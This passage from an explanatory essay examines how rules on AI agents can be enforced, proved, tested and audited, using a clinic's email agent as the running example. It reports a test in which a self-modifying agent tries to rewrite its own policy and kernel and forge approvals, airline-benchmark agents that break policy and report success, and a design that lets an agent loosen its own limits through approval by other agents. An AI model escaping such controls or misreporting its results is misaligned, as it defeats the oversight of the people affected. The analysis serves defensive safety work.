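Applying the rule requires knowing whether the email contains a patient's record. If a neural network decides that, the clinic also has to prove the network's computation, which may involve billions of multiplications. Neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, but proof systems use exact arithmetic on a finite set of numbers, so the computation has to be converted. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) reports that this conversion often makes the computation 1,000 to 10,000 times larger, and describes such proofs as infeasible for interactive use of large language models.

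*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove inference by Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.36 seconds to verify. If the clinic needed one such proof for each of 200 emails a day, each day's proofs would take nearly 22 hours to generate.

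Memory is another obstacle. *ZKTorch* (2025) also presents proofs for Llama-2-7B, and for the image, speech and language models in a standard benchmark for small devices. The experiments used a single server, but it had 4 terabytes of memory.

Proving a model's computation is easier if the model is split up. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) notes that even GPT-2-Small, with 124 million parameters, needs more than a billion equations when treated as one piece. Wang proves each layer separately, in two parts, and links the layers with hashes, which reduces peak memory. Each part has a proof of about 3.5 kilobytes, so GPT-2-Small, with 12 layers, would need about 84 kilobytes in all. The method replaces some of the model's functions with approximations from 16-bit tables, so a borderline email might conceivably get a different verdict than it would from the original model.

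Proofs with weaker guarantees can take much less computation. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a whole run of the model in 5.8 milliseconds and opens selected values for inspection. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds. But the evidence is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and includes some of the model's weights. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about how models behave rather than standard cryptography.

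The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says that proofs for realistic language models are becoming more practical, but calls the systems "early-stage infrastructure". For now, the clinic could run its neural judge in attested hardware and use a zero-knowledge proof only for the consent rule. The regulator would then have to trust the hardware for the judge's classification but not for the consent check.

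### Testing the phrase "proof of ethical conduct"

Suppose the clinic produces a valid proof that its rules allowed the physiotherapy referral. The patient could still have good reason to complain, even if the clinic calls this a proof of ethical conduct.

The rule may be wrong. If it treats consent to a referral as consent to disclose everything, the proof will be valid even when the attachment describes the patient's treatment for depression. Sharma acknowledges the same limit in EHV, where a harmful action that follows the rules receives a clean compliance record.

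The input may be false. If the receptionist recorded another patient's consent under this patient's name, the record is in the register and the equations still hold. Attestation wouldn't help, because the approved kernel would read the same false entry.

The proof may also show only that the policy file is unaltered, as Aegis's Proof of Conduct possibly does.

Even a proof of the full consent statement covers only the email with digest *a*. The mail server might send a different attachment, or the agent might send the record by another route. Rhodes and Kang similarly argue that an attested program can still take an unauthorised series of actions, and that a proof of a computation doesn't connect that computation to a lasting effect. "Proof of rule evaluation" would be a more accurate name.

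The techniques address different weaknesses, so the clinic might reasonably combine them:

| Evidence | What it proves | Whom one must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Somebody with the key signed this statement | The key holder and the program that used the key | Usually well under a millisecond |
| Hash-linked log with co-signers | Nobody has changed or removed a record since the co-signers signed | Enough of the co-signers, and whoever wrote the records | About 2.7 ms for a simple action, including the checks, and 1.1 KB for eight events (Rhodes and Kang) |
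| Attestation | The approved program started in isolated memory and, if it signs its results, produced this one | The chip manufacturer, often the cloud provider, and whoever reviewed the code and supplied its data | About 98 ms per report and 25–38% slower operation (Jin and colleagues) |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated computation gave this result on a secret input that matches the public digests | Whoever designed the proof system, wrote the equations and supplied the input | 9.4 ms for a policy check, unconfirmed (Mazzocchetti); 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters |

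## How reliable enforcement is under faults and attack

Premise 5 is that the kernel, its keys and its rules are intact and working. Much of this is ordinary software reliability. The clinic needs its kernel to keep refusing forbidden emails when a server crashes or somebody attacks it, and to keep allowing permitted ones the rest of the time. As evidence, developers can offer a proof, a set of tests or a record of the kernel in daily use, and each supports a different conclusion. Published work on enforcement kernels contains many tests, a few proofs and very little record of use.

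### Failing closed and what it costs

For a single request, fail-closed means anything other than a valid "allow", including a timeout or a crash, counts as a refusal. For the whole system, it means the agent can't run without a working kernel. The clinic needs both, because an agent started without the kernel's address might act without ever sending the kernel a request.

The price is availability. Suppose an email has to pass four checks in a row, as in Dobrin and Chmiel's Unfireable Safety Kernel, and each check works 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all four are working is:

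*0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.996*

Over the 8,760 hours in a year, a single check would be down for about 9 hours and the chain for about 35. If the kernel also needs the consent register, and the register is just as reliable, the total rises to about 44 hours. During those hours the clinic sends no referrals. Staff who can't send mail for a whole morning may use a private account, which has no gate.

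If the four checks fail independently, total downtime is close to the worst case, in which their outages never overlap. If all four run on one server and fail only when it does, they go down together and the total stays near 9 hours. The clinic can also run a spare copy of each check. Two independent copies of a check would both be down for about 32 seconds a year, but copies that load the same faulty policy will crash together.

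A fail-open gate allows any action it can't check. The clinic can still send mail when the gate fails, but an attacker who crashes the gate can send whatever they like. A fail-closed gate blocks actions it can't check, so crashing it stops the clinic's mail. The clinic has to decide which harm it would rather risk.

### What the Unfireable kernel's proofs cover

Dobrin and Chmiel offer machine-checked proofs at two levels that their kernel fails closed. At the more abstract level, they described the gates in logic and gave the description to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. They asked it for a counterexample to this statement:

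*In every state, if the gates let an action through and the configuration is fail-closed, then the kernel answered "allow" and the connection to it did not fail.*

Z3 showed that the model contains no counterexample, but a claim can pass this test trivially, for instance if the model's gates never let anything through. To guard against this, Dobrin and Chmiel had Z3 confirm that the model also allows a fail-open configuration. This shows that the condition about the configuration matters, but not that a fail-closed gate ever lets an action through. They also report non-vacuity checks on individual gates, which may show that it does.

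A model can differ from the program that people run, so Dobrin and Chmiel also used Kani, a tool that checks code in the Rust programming language for every possible input. They applied it to one function in the circuit breaker, the part of the client library that stops contacting the kernel after repeated failures. The function has three inputs: the breaker's state, whether a waiting period is over, and whether a trial request is already under way. Three states and two yes-or-no values make twelve cases:

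| Breaker's state | When a request may go ahead |
|---|---|
| Closed (normal working) | Always |
| Open (after failures) | Only once the waiting period is over |
| Half-open (testing for recovery) | Only if no other trial request is under way |

Kani verified four properties that together amount to this table. The production software calls the same function, so the proof applies to shipped code, which is an advantage over verifying a separate model. Still, twelve cases are few enough to check by hand, and Dobrin and Chmiel include an ordinary test that runs all twelve.

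The proof is also limited to the breaker's decision whether to contact the kernel, and does not cover the kernel's decision about the email. Dobrin and Chmiel say that they tested, but did not prove, the policy evaluation, the signing of decisions and the log's Merkle-tree code. A kernel could satisfy all four properties and still misread the consent rule every time. The function also does not check its inputs, and Dobrin and Chmiel have yet to establish whether an overloaded breaker still receives accurate information about the kernel's condition.

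### Proving that no action breaks the policy

A proof can cover much more of the path between the agent and its effects. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verify the core of PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. They assume the AI model could attempt any action, so the result doesn't depend on how the model was trained or how capable it is. The policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace, use only listed tools and take a limited number of steps.

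Their argument has three stages:

1. They write an abstract model of the framework and prove that no sequence of actions makes it break the policy.
2. They write a more detailed model and prove that each of its steps corresponds to a step of the abstract one, with the same action.
3. Any run of the detailed model therefore has an abstract twin. The twin obeys the policy, and the correspondence carries this over to the run.

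Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verified the argument and compiled the program to Python. Moon and Varshney call this kind of proof a universal guarantee because it covers every action the interface allows. An empirical guarantee covers only tested cases, and a distributional one covers inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

PocketFlow's interface has only four kinds of action, which keeps the proof manageable. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that the guarantee would be worth little if one of the actions were "run any command". They also assume that the agent can affect things only through this interface, which is Premise 1.

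Moon and Varshney found a less obvious weakness in their own method, which uses language models to write most of the formal text. In one set of trials, the model left a field of the specification unused, so the safety statement applied to an empty list and was trivially true. Dafny accepted it, and so did three further checks they had designed to catch weak specifications. At the clinic, the equivalent would be proving that every recorded outside address is on the approved list when the program never records any.

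### Ethical Hyper-Velocity and its 324 states

Sharma's Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV), published in May 2026, checks commands earlier than the other systems do. A language model produces text one token, or word fragment, at a time by scoring every possible next token. EHV turns the policy into an automaton and, at each step, gives every token the automaton forbids a probability of zero, so the model can't complete a forbidden command.

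In Sharma's example, a regulator halves the permitted dose of vincristine, a cancer drug for children, from 1.5 to 0.75 milligrams per square metre of body surface. Once the new rule is active, the model can't write a higher dose, but it can still write a permitted dose that is dangerous in combination with another drug.

Sharma wrote a formal model of EHV in TLA+, a language for describing systems that change over time, and checked it with a program called TLC. TLC starts from the initial state and explores every state that can follow, until it finds no new ones. It generated 1,738 states, of which 324 were distinct, none more than eight levels deep. In all of them, EHV denied every invalid action.

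TLC checked every order in which policy updates, network failures and agent actions could occur within the model, including orders that a tester might never think of. Sharma appeals to the "small-scope hypothesis", the view that most design errors already appear in small models. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it has not been proved for EHV.

The model is very small, with five policy versions and three actions, named "safe dosage", "unsafe dosage" and "escalate case". Its main assumption, reflected in these names, is that each dose is already known to be safe or unsafe. TLC checked that EHV denies an action labelled invalid, but not whether the real policy labels doses correctly, which a hospital would also want to know. Sharma lists a correct policy among the trust assumptions, along with intact hardware and properly signed updates. The model also leaves out several agents acting at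 once and realistic conflicts between policy updates.

EHV is an extreme example of the tradeoff between failing closed and staying available. The hardware re-checks the policy once per "epoch", which Sharma sets at 60 seconds for health care. If a node can't reach the attestation service for longer than that, it denies everything. Sharma points out that an attacker could therefore halt every agent in a hospital by jamming the network for a minute, and suggests providing several routes to the service.

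Longer epochs would make such halts rarer but leave old rules in force for longer. Sharma calculates that a group of agents taking 500,000 actions an hour could take about 8,194 under an outdated policy before a 60-second epoch ended. An emergency reset can shorten the wait, but false resets could overload the system, so EHV limits how often it accepts resets. Sharma did not measure any speeds, and the paper's figure of less than a millisecond per check is a design target.

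### How Dobrin and Chmiel tested their kernel

Tests run the real software, including the parts that nobody has proved correct. Dobrin and Chmiel rewrote their Python kernel in Rust and, before switching, sent 1,000 generated requests to both versions. The signed answers were identical except in four fields that had to differ, such as the time of issue. Both versions also rejected all 17 classes of attack in a separate set and gave the same reasons. This agreement shows that the rewrite preserved the old behaviour, including any mistakes.

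After the switch, Dobrin and Chmiel began replaying test requests against the live system every day. The first run found nine differences that the earlier sampled checks had missed. Some concerned only the stated reason for a decision or the order of the checks, but one category was "decision drift", which presumably means that the two versions disagreed about whether to allow something. They sorted the nine into Rust code that needed correcting, outdated tests, and semantic errors in the Rust version, but did not give the number in each group. They also say the daily set had "grown" to 570 requests, which is hard to reconcile with the original 1,000.

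With 20 requests at a time, the Rust version of the kernel returned 99% of answers within 496.9 milliseconds, compared with 920.0 for the Python version. With 100 at a time, the Rust version slowed down markedly. It also passed a production test that required 99% of answers within 10 milliseconds, but the load in that test is not stated. A clinic that sends 200 emails a day would hardly notice a half-second delay, but slowdowns under load may matter more to it because requests that time out are refused.

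More than eighty tests cover attacks such as forged signatures, replayed approvals, borrowed identities and tampering with the log. The most ambitious tests put the kernel in charge of a system that modifies its own software, running in a copy of the company's production setup:

| Test | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision function alone | 100 | No bypass |
| Clean virtual machine | 102 | No bypass |
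| Full application with the compiled kernel | 6,038 | No bypass; the kernel rejected 3,015 forgeries |
| Self-modifying agent trying to escape | 1,000 | 704 changes to protected parts refused, 296 harmless changes allowed |
| The same agent with the kill switch on | 300 | All refused, including 91 harmless changes |

The first three rows total 6,240 exchanges with the gate. In the escape test, the agent tried to rewrite the policy, the kernel and other protected parts. It could forge approvals and create its own keys, but Dobrin and Chmiel assumed that it could not read the operator's key or change the settings of the program that holds the policy.

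They caution that finding no bypass is evidence about the kinds of attack they tried, but does not prove that other kinds would fail. The test also covered only the kernel's decisions, not whether authorised changes persisted. Outsiders can rerun the proofs and most of the tests from the public code, but not the escape test, which needs the company's larger system. No outside team has yet attacked a live installation.

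### What "no bypass in 704 attempts" means

Suppose each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of getting through. The chance that none of *n* attempts succeeds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the largest *p* that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)⁷⁰⁴ = 0.05*

The solution is about 0.42%. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of trials, gives 0.43%. So on these assumptions, 704 refusals out of 704 are consistent with a kernel that lets through 4 of every 1,000 attempts. For the 6,240 exchanges, the same method gives an upper bound of about 0.05%. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million would require about 3 million attempts without a failure.

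The assumptions are generous, however, because a kernel that follows fixed rules will normally give the same answer to the same request. Repeating a failed attack 100 times therefore reveals little more than trying it once. In the smallest test, the 100 attempts fell into eight classes. If each class counts as one trial, zero successes give an upper bound of about 31% on the attack success rate.

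Even that figure would be valid only if the classes were a random sample of all possible attacks. Dobrin and Chmiel chose them, and developers naturally think of the attacks they have already defended against. An intruder looks for the ones they missed, such as using hard links against Tether. Once an intruder finds one that works, the relevant failure rate is close to 100%, regardless of the average.

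The tests are still useful because they show that particular forgeries fail against the compiled program. If the developers rerun them after each change, the tests also show that the same vulnerabilities haven't returned, but the results can't be used to estimate the probability that the next attacker will fail.

### Wrong refusals and finished work

Evaluations should count wrong refusals separately. In the escape test, the kernel allowed all 296 harmless changes, but it was applying a list of protected components, which is much easier than applying a rule about what an email reveals. Gates can also help an agent finish its work by blocking an action that would have spoiled the result.

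In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested AI agents on a benchmark that simulates an airline's customer service. The airline's booking tools accept any well-formed command, even one that breaks the airline's policy. If an agent cancels a ticket that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel, no error appears, and the agent may report success. The benchmark still counts the task as a failure because it checks the final state of the booking database. Such silent errors made up 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed.

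Each of the four gates is a short piece of ordinary code that reads the database before the agent changes it. If a change breaks a rule, the gate blocks it and returns the reason to the agent. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, attempted 50 tasks five times each. It succeeded in 29.6% of attempts without the gates and 42.0% with them, and the share of tasks it completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. A second experiment with 15 new attempts per task showed almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

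Success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on the 26 tasks in which a gate intervened at least once, which is where an improvement would be expected if the gates caused it. On the other 24 tasks it rose by 5 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

The gates varied greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each block with a correct solution to the task, and included a fifth gate that they had considered but left out of the final set:

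| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Apply the baggage allowance | 42 | 2 |
| Basic-economy rule (not in the final set) | 18 | 15 |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

About one block in five was wrong, and the baggage gate caused 40 of the 63 errors. Its decisions were consistent, as a fixed rule's should be, but usually wrong. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the improvement. That is a little puzzling, since removing it from the set of five lowered success by only 2 points, perhaps because another gate caught some of the same bookings. Removing any one of the other four raised success by 3 to 6 points.

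A correct refusal doesn't guarantee that the agent recovers. In one task, a gate kept blocking the agent, which never found a permitted alternative and failed all five times. In another, the user lied to obtain a cancellation. Agents with the gate passed all 16 trials, while agents without it passed at most one in 16. The gate worked because it checked the booking itself instead of relying on what the user said.

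With the newer GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues ran that experiment only once and call the result only suggestive. In a simulated shop, where the tools already reject forbidden changes, a set of gates brought no benefit. The success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, but the difference could be due to chance, and a coding mistake in the gates explains much of it. Gates seem most useful where a tool would otherwise carry out a forbidden change.

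These results may not generalise far. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's policy, tested them on a single set of tasks, and didn't check whether a firmer instruction to the model would have worked as well. Some of the benefit may come from the explanation given with each refusal. The gates also fail open, meaning that a change goes through if its gate crashes, so the results don't include the delays that a fail-closed kernel would cause. The clinic's mail server resembles the airline's tools in that it will send any attachment to any valid address, but the clinic would have to count its own wrong refusals.

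### What outages at Google and Cloudflare add

Running a system in production can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for or prove anything about. Dobrin and Chmiel say that their kernel runs in production, but they don't report how often it has failed or how many harmless actions it has blocked. The closest evidence so far comes from large internet companies, whose networks also check requests against policies.

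On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud suffered a worldwide outage that started in Service Control, which checks requests against quotas and policies. According to Google's account, quoted in Willison (2025), engineers had earlier released a new kind of check region by region, but the faulty code never ran during that release because only a particular policy change would trigger it. On the day of the outage, somebody added a policy with blank fields. The policy reached every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google said it would have caught the fault in staging if it had put the feature behind a switch and turned it on gradually.

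Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, had similar trouble twice that year. Its *Code Orange* (2025) reports an outage of about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November and another of about 25 minutes on 5 December, which affected 28% of the applications behind its network. The November outage began with a faulty data file for a system that detects automated visitors. In both cases, Cloudflare found code that assumed its input would always be valid. Some of that code was in Rust, the language of the Unfireable kernel. Rust prevents many memory errors, but a Rust program can still halt when something unexpected happens.

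An enforcement kernel that crashed in this way would satisfy a theorem about failing closed, because no forbidden action would get through, but the clinic would be unable to send any mail. Repairs can also be difficult. Cloudflare had trouble because its engineers relied on the company's own security products to reach the tools they needed. It has since set up backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026.

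Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes gradually and withdraws them automatically if problems appear. If a system can't read new data, it keeps using the last version that worked, which Cloudflare calls failing "stale". If no old version is available, the system fails open or closed, whichever engineers chose in advance for that case.

The clinic could do something similar, but it would have to treat its rules and its data differently. If a new policy file is unreadable, yesterday's consent rule is probably still good. Yesterday's copy of the consent register is riskier to rely on, because a patient may have withdrawn her consent this morning.

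## Changing the rules and auditing their use

A new policy file can load without errors and still contain a rule that the clinic should never have adopted. Suppose an administrator adds an exception for a company that buys medical data. The kernel will then let the agent send patients' records to that company, and the log will be accurate. Premise 5 therefore depends partly on who can change the rules and on whether anyone outside the clinic would notice the change.

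### What "immutable" can mean

A developer who calls a policy "immutable" may mean that nobody can change it, or only that nobody can change it secretly. In ordinary software, anyone with the right password can change a policy without others knowing.

| Policy | How the clinic could add an emergency exception | What a patient could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change it | Only by replacing the kernel | That the original rule still applies, if the clinic still uses that kernel |
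| Nobody can change it silently | By publishing the digest of the new version | That the rule changed, and when |
| An authority can change it | The authority approves a new version | Whatever the authority chooses to tell her |

A system can also let an authority change the policy while exposing every change. Dobrin and Chmiel intend their kernel to work this way. Its operator signs each policy with a key that others can check.

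A manufacturer could make a policy impossible to change, for example by burning the policy's digest into a chip. But the clinic could still unplug the chip and buy a different kernel, so the guarantee covers the device but not the clinic's conduct.

PunkGo runs on a person's own computer, and Zhang gives the owner's "root" account full power over the system's settings. Only people can create agents, and an agent can't delete or demote a person. The owner can also list actions that must wait for a person's approval. Giving the owner full power is sensible when the rules protect the owner. At the clinic, the owner would be the clinic but the rules protect its patients, so an all-powerful owner is harder to accept.

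### How Aegis amends its policy

A table in Mazzocchetti's 2026 preprint lists the ethics policy as immutable, although the text allows a quorum to amend it. The policy can therefore change, but nobody is supposed to change it silently.

Mazzocchetti describes the procedure most fully for a case in which the governed agent itself wants to adjust its "ethical weightings", perhaps to work more efficiently:

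1. The agent submits a justification to five validators. These are also autonomous agents, each with its own enforcement kernel.
2. Each validator evaluates the request independently. If fewer than three approve, the agent returns to its last approved settings.
3. If three or more approve, the "Auctor" reseals the policy and declares a new Genesis Lock.
4. EVA, the component that checks the agent's outputs, verifies the new declaration before the agent resumes work.

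When the policy itself changes, the system must also publish the new policy digest. Validator membership rotates every 10,000 decisions to make the validators harder to capture. At 200 emails a day, the clinic's validators would serve for 50 days.

Mazzocchetti uses "Auctor" both for the founding authority and for each of the five validators, so it is unclear who reseals the policy. If only the founder's key can reseal it, the founder can veto any amendment. The founder might also be able to reseal it without a vote, unless something checks the validators' signatures first.

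The procedure as described also doesn't require a person to take part. People write the first policy, but an agent could then propose looser limits on itself and three other agents could approve them. The clinic's patients would probably expect a doctor or a patients' representative to have a vote.

### Three approvals out of five

Mazzocchetti states that the arrangement is safe with one "Byzantine" validator, meaning one that may fail in any way, including by sending false messages. The following calculation, which is not in the preprint, suggests that safety in that case requires more than three approvals.

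As with co-signers, any two groups of *q* validators drawn from *n* share at least 2*q* − *n* members. With three approvals out of five, two groups may share only one validator. If that validator is dishonest, it can help approve two conflicting amendments.

Suppose the clinic has two sites, each with its own kernel, and the connection between them fails. Validators A, B and E approve an amendment that lets the agent send records to any hospital in an emergency. Validators C, D and E approve another that requires a doctor's permission first. The four honest validators each approved one amendment and never saw the other, but E signed both. The two sites now enforce different rules, and each has three valid signatures for its own.

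| Approvals needed, out of five | Smallest overlap between two groups | Honest members in that overlap, if one validator is dishonest | Can the others still act if one validator stops responding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | No |

Requiring four approvals would therefore be better. An honest validator that has approved one amendment should refuse to approve a conflicting one, so the second amendment could not reach four. Three approvals would be enough if there were only four validators, because any two groups of three would then share at least two members. Adding a fifth validator without raising the quorum makes the system weaker. However, requiring four approvals lets any two validators block an urgent correction.

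A single ordered log can solve the same problem without a larger quorum. Each amendment would name the digest of the policy it replaces, and the kernels would apply amendments in log order. If two amendments named the same policy, the kernels would apply the first and reject the second, because the policy it named would no longer be current. In PunkGo, a single component orders all events, and Zhang notes that using several would require a consensus protocol. Aegis might get this protection from a single Auctor that never reseals the same version twice.

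This works only if both sites see the same log. If the log's operator can show each site a different log, the conflict returns, so the clinic would need enough co-signers to prevent that. A site that loses its connection to the log would have to keep the old policy or stop.

An ordered log doesn't help if the validators approve a single bad amendment. Suppose each validator has a 10% chance of wrongly approving one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three of the five do so is about 0.9%. If all five run the same AI model and always make the same mistakes, the chance is 10%. Raising the quorum from three to four would cut the chance to about 0.05% if mistakes are independent, but would leave it at 10% if they are shared.

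Mazzocchetti does not say whether the validators share a model. If they do, the same misleading justification could persuade all five, even though their separate kernels may stop a break-in from spreading. Rotating the validators wouldn't help if the replacements run the same model. Human validators can have a similar problem, since five employees of the clinic may all be reluctant to vote against their manager.

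### The case for rules without an override

Some designers want rules that no administrator can override, because the people who can suspend a rule are often the people it is meant to restrain. The administrator who wants to sell medical data is one example. An attacker who steals an administrator's password can also suspend rules, and an agent might persuade an administrator to do so.

In *Lex Digitalis*, Mazzocchetti adds that an AI system may act before a court can issue an order. He imagines a military drone with the laws of war in its sealed policy. If someone tells it to target a civilian zone, it halts, with "No override. No workaround." He also describes a lender that can't secretly change how its software scores applicants.

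Mazzocchetti compares these sealed rules to the entrenched clauses of a constitution, which a government can't change by an ordinary vote. The comparison supports making amendments difficult, but not impossible. It fits Aegis poorly, because three out of five is the smallest possible majority, while the model law in *Lex Digitalis* calls for the equivalent of a supermajority. A kernel also applies its text as written, even in unforeseen cases where courts would interpret a constitution.

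A sealed rule also preserves its authors' mistakes. The clinic's kernel, for example, would keep sending full records with referrals until somebody changed the rule. Mazzocchetti replies that several parties can amend the policy together, which is a fair answer if they can act quickly. For the most urgent corrections, the clinic could let one person suspend the agent's outgoing email immediately, while requiring several people to approve any new permission.

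Emergencies leave even less time. When another hospital needs an unconscious patient's record, the clinic can't assemble four validators. The usual remedy is to write an exception into the policy in advance, so that no one has to override it. The exception lets one doctor release one record in an emergency if they give a reason, and the kernel logs the release and notifies the patient later. But staff may start to use the exception whenever getting consent is inconvenient, so somebody has to check how often they use it.

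In *Lex Digitalis*, Mazzocchetti also proposes backup kernels and "appeal mechanisms" for cases where a hardware fault wrongly halts a system. The 2026 preprint, however, allows no appeal, and only the validators can reverse a shutdown.

### Article 14 and the power to intervene

The validators' power over shutdowns could become a legal problem in Europe. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of systems classed as high-risk to make human oversight possible. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state".

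People can still stop the agent or ignore its suggestions when a kernel is in place. The difficulty arises when a doctor wants to reverse the kernel's refusal. If the kernel is part of the high-risk system, its refusal might count as an output, and the doctor might need a way to release the email. If the kernel is a separate security control, the duty might not extend to it. The wording of Article 14 doesn't settle this.

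The recital behind Article 14, an introductory passage that explains the law's purpose, calls for built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself" and a system that is "responsive to the human operator", as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. This supports a gate that the agent can't bypass, but offers little support for a gate that no person can open, or for letting five other AI agents decide whether to open it.

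Defenders of fixed rules can reply that human oversight often works badly. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes an expert who complains that too many people see oversight "as a panacea". People sometimes misjudge an AI system's decisions, partly because they may not know how it reached them. Article 14 of the Act also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

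This is a good reason not to let one tired employee override any rule, but it doesn't justify having no override. Most objections to overrides apply only to those that a single person can use in secret. Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match by a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. The clinic could likewise require two people to approve an override that can wait, and one doctor in an emergency.

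### Auditing one month of the clinic's agent

An auditor can check whether the clinic followed these arrangements. Suppose the agent proposed 4,400 emails in September, and the kernel allowed 4,000 and refused 400. Suppose too that the clinic changed its consent rule on 14 September.

The auditor first checks the rules. The log records a policy digest for each decision, so the auditor fetches both versions of the policy, hashes them and compares the results with the logged digests. Rhodes and Kang describe registers in which an auditor could look up a contract by its hash, the dates on which a signing key was valid, and any revocations. They judge each action by what was in force at the time, so an email that the kernel properly allowed on 10 September remains valid even if the patient withdrew her consent on 20 September.

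Next, the auditor looks at who approved the change on the 14th. Enough validators should have signed it, using keys that were valid that day, and the new version should reference the one it replaced. The auditor should also check who holds the keys, because four valid signatures don't show that four people approved the change if one administrator holds all four keys. The auditor should examine changes to thresholds just as closely.

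The auditor can then recompute the decisions. The consent rule takes little compute, so a program can apply the right version of it to the saved inputs for all 4,400 emails instead of a sample. These inputs must include what the consent register returned at the time, because the register may have changed since. If the program finds that the kernel allowed an email that the rule forbids, the kernel may have a fault, or somebody may have altered an input or failed to save one.

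Recomputing can't reveal an email that never reached the kernel, so the auditor must also compare the log with records from outside the system. The best source is a list of sent messages obtained directly from the mail provider, covering every account the clinic uses. The auditor looks for emails missing from the log, which the agent may have sent by another route, and for log records with no matching email, which may only mean that the server crashed.

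The front-desk mailbox will take the most work, since any emails from the agent's script will be mixed in with the receptionist's own. The address of the computer that logged in may distinguish them. The auditor should check web uploads and calendar invitations in the same way, where records exist.

A person needs to read the refused emails. If an auditor reads 60 of the 400, chosen at random, and finds that 6 were harmless, the best estimate is that 10% of the refusals were wrong, with a plausible range of about 5% to 20%. The auditor should also check what happened after each wrong refusal, since one that delayed treatment by a week matters more than one that a receptionist corrected in a minute.

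The auditor also needs to read a random sample of the allowed emails, because recomputing a decision repeats any mistake in the rule or its inputs. If the auditor reads 300 and finds no improper disclosure, the true rate is probably below 1%, using the same shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of trials. There could still be up to 40 improper disclosures among the 4,000.

Finally, the auditor examines what people did. If a doctor approved 40 emergency releases in two minutes, the log may record 40 valid approvals that involved very little oversight. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that ordinary system logs miss failures of this kind, such as confusion about who was responsible. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* makes a similar point that organisational charts don't show that anyone exercised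 oversight. Better evidence would identify the reviewer, what they could decide, what should have made them intervene, and who they could pass a difficult case to.

### Decisions that don't recompute

The consent rule should give the same answer every time, but a trained model may not. The clinic might use a language model to decide whether an email describes a patient's record, and the provider may have replaced that model by October. Some models also choose their words partly at random, so the auditor would need the same random seed to reproduce the answer.

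Even the same model can give the same email slightly different scores. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can matter. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a typical computer gives 0.6 in one order and 0.6000000000000001 in another. A model does billions of these calculations, and different hardware may do them in a different order. If the gate blocks scores of 0.5 or more, an email that scored 0.4999 in September might score 0.5001 in the audit. The kernel would then appear to have allowed an email it should have blocked, even though nobody had tampered with anything.

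Rhodes and Kang prove that replaying an execution gives the original result, but only if the software is deterministic and every input has been captured. They warn that the model available later may not match the original. They have not yet reported how well replay works after 30 days, roughly the delay in a monthly audit.

The auditor can avoid part of the problem by treating the judge's original score as a saved input and checking exactly whether the kernel obeyed it. To check whether the score itself was any good, the auditor could run the judge again, ignore very small differences, and have a person read the emails whose scores changed substantially or fell close to the threshold.

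### What the auditor may see

An auditor has to read about a patient's illness to decide whether an email disclosed it, so the audit itself spreads the information that the rule protects. A log that contains only digests avoids this, but the auditor can't tell from a digest whether an email was harmless.

The clinic might let the auditor read the sampled emails on its premises, under a duty of confidentiality, and publish only the totals. A zero-knowledge proof could verify the consent check without revealing names, but Rhodes and Kang leave open how to prove that an execution was valid without revealing the full record. For now, patients would have to trust the auditor's reading of the emails, since they can't see one another's emails.

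Keeping evidence for later audits creates a further risk, because saved emails and consent records are attractive to thieves. If the clinic deletes them, the auditor can no longer recompute the decisions that relied on them, since the records can't be recovered from a digest alone. The clinic has to keep the records long enough for an audit, but no longer than data-protection law allows.

### What the law currently requires

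Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation in use. A change to the kernel's policy might count as a substantial modification if the original assessment did not foresee it, which would be another reason to log every version of the policy.

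According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk AI systems must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

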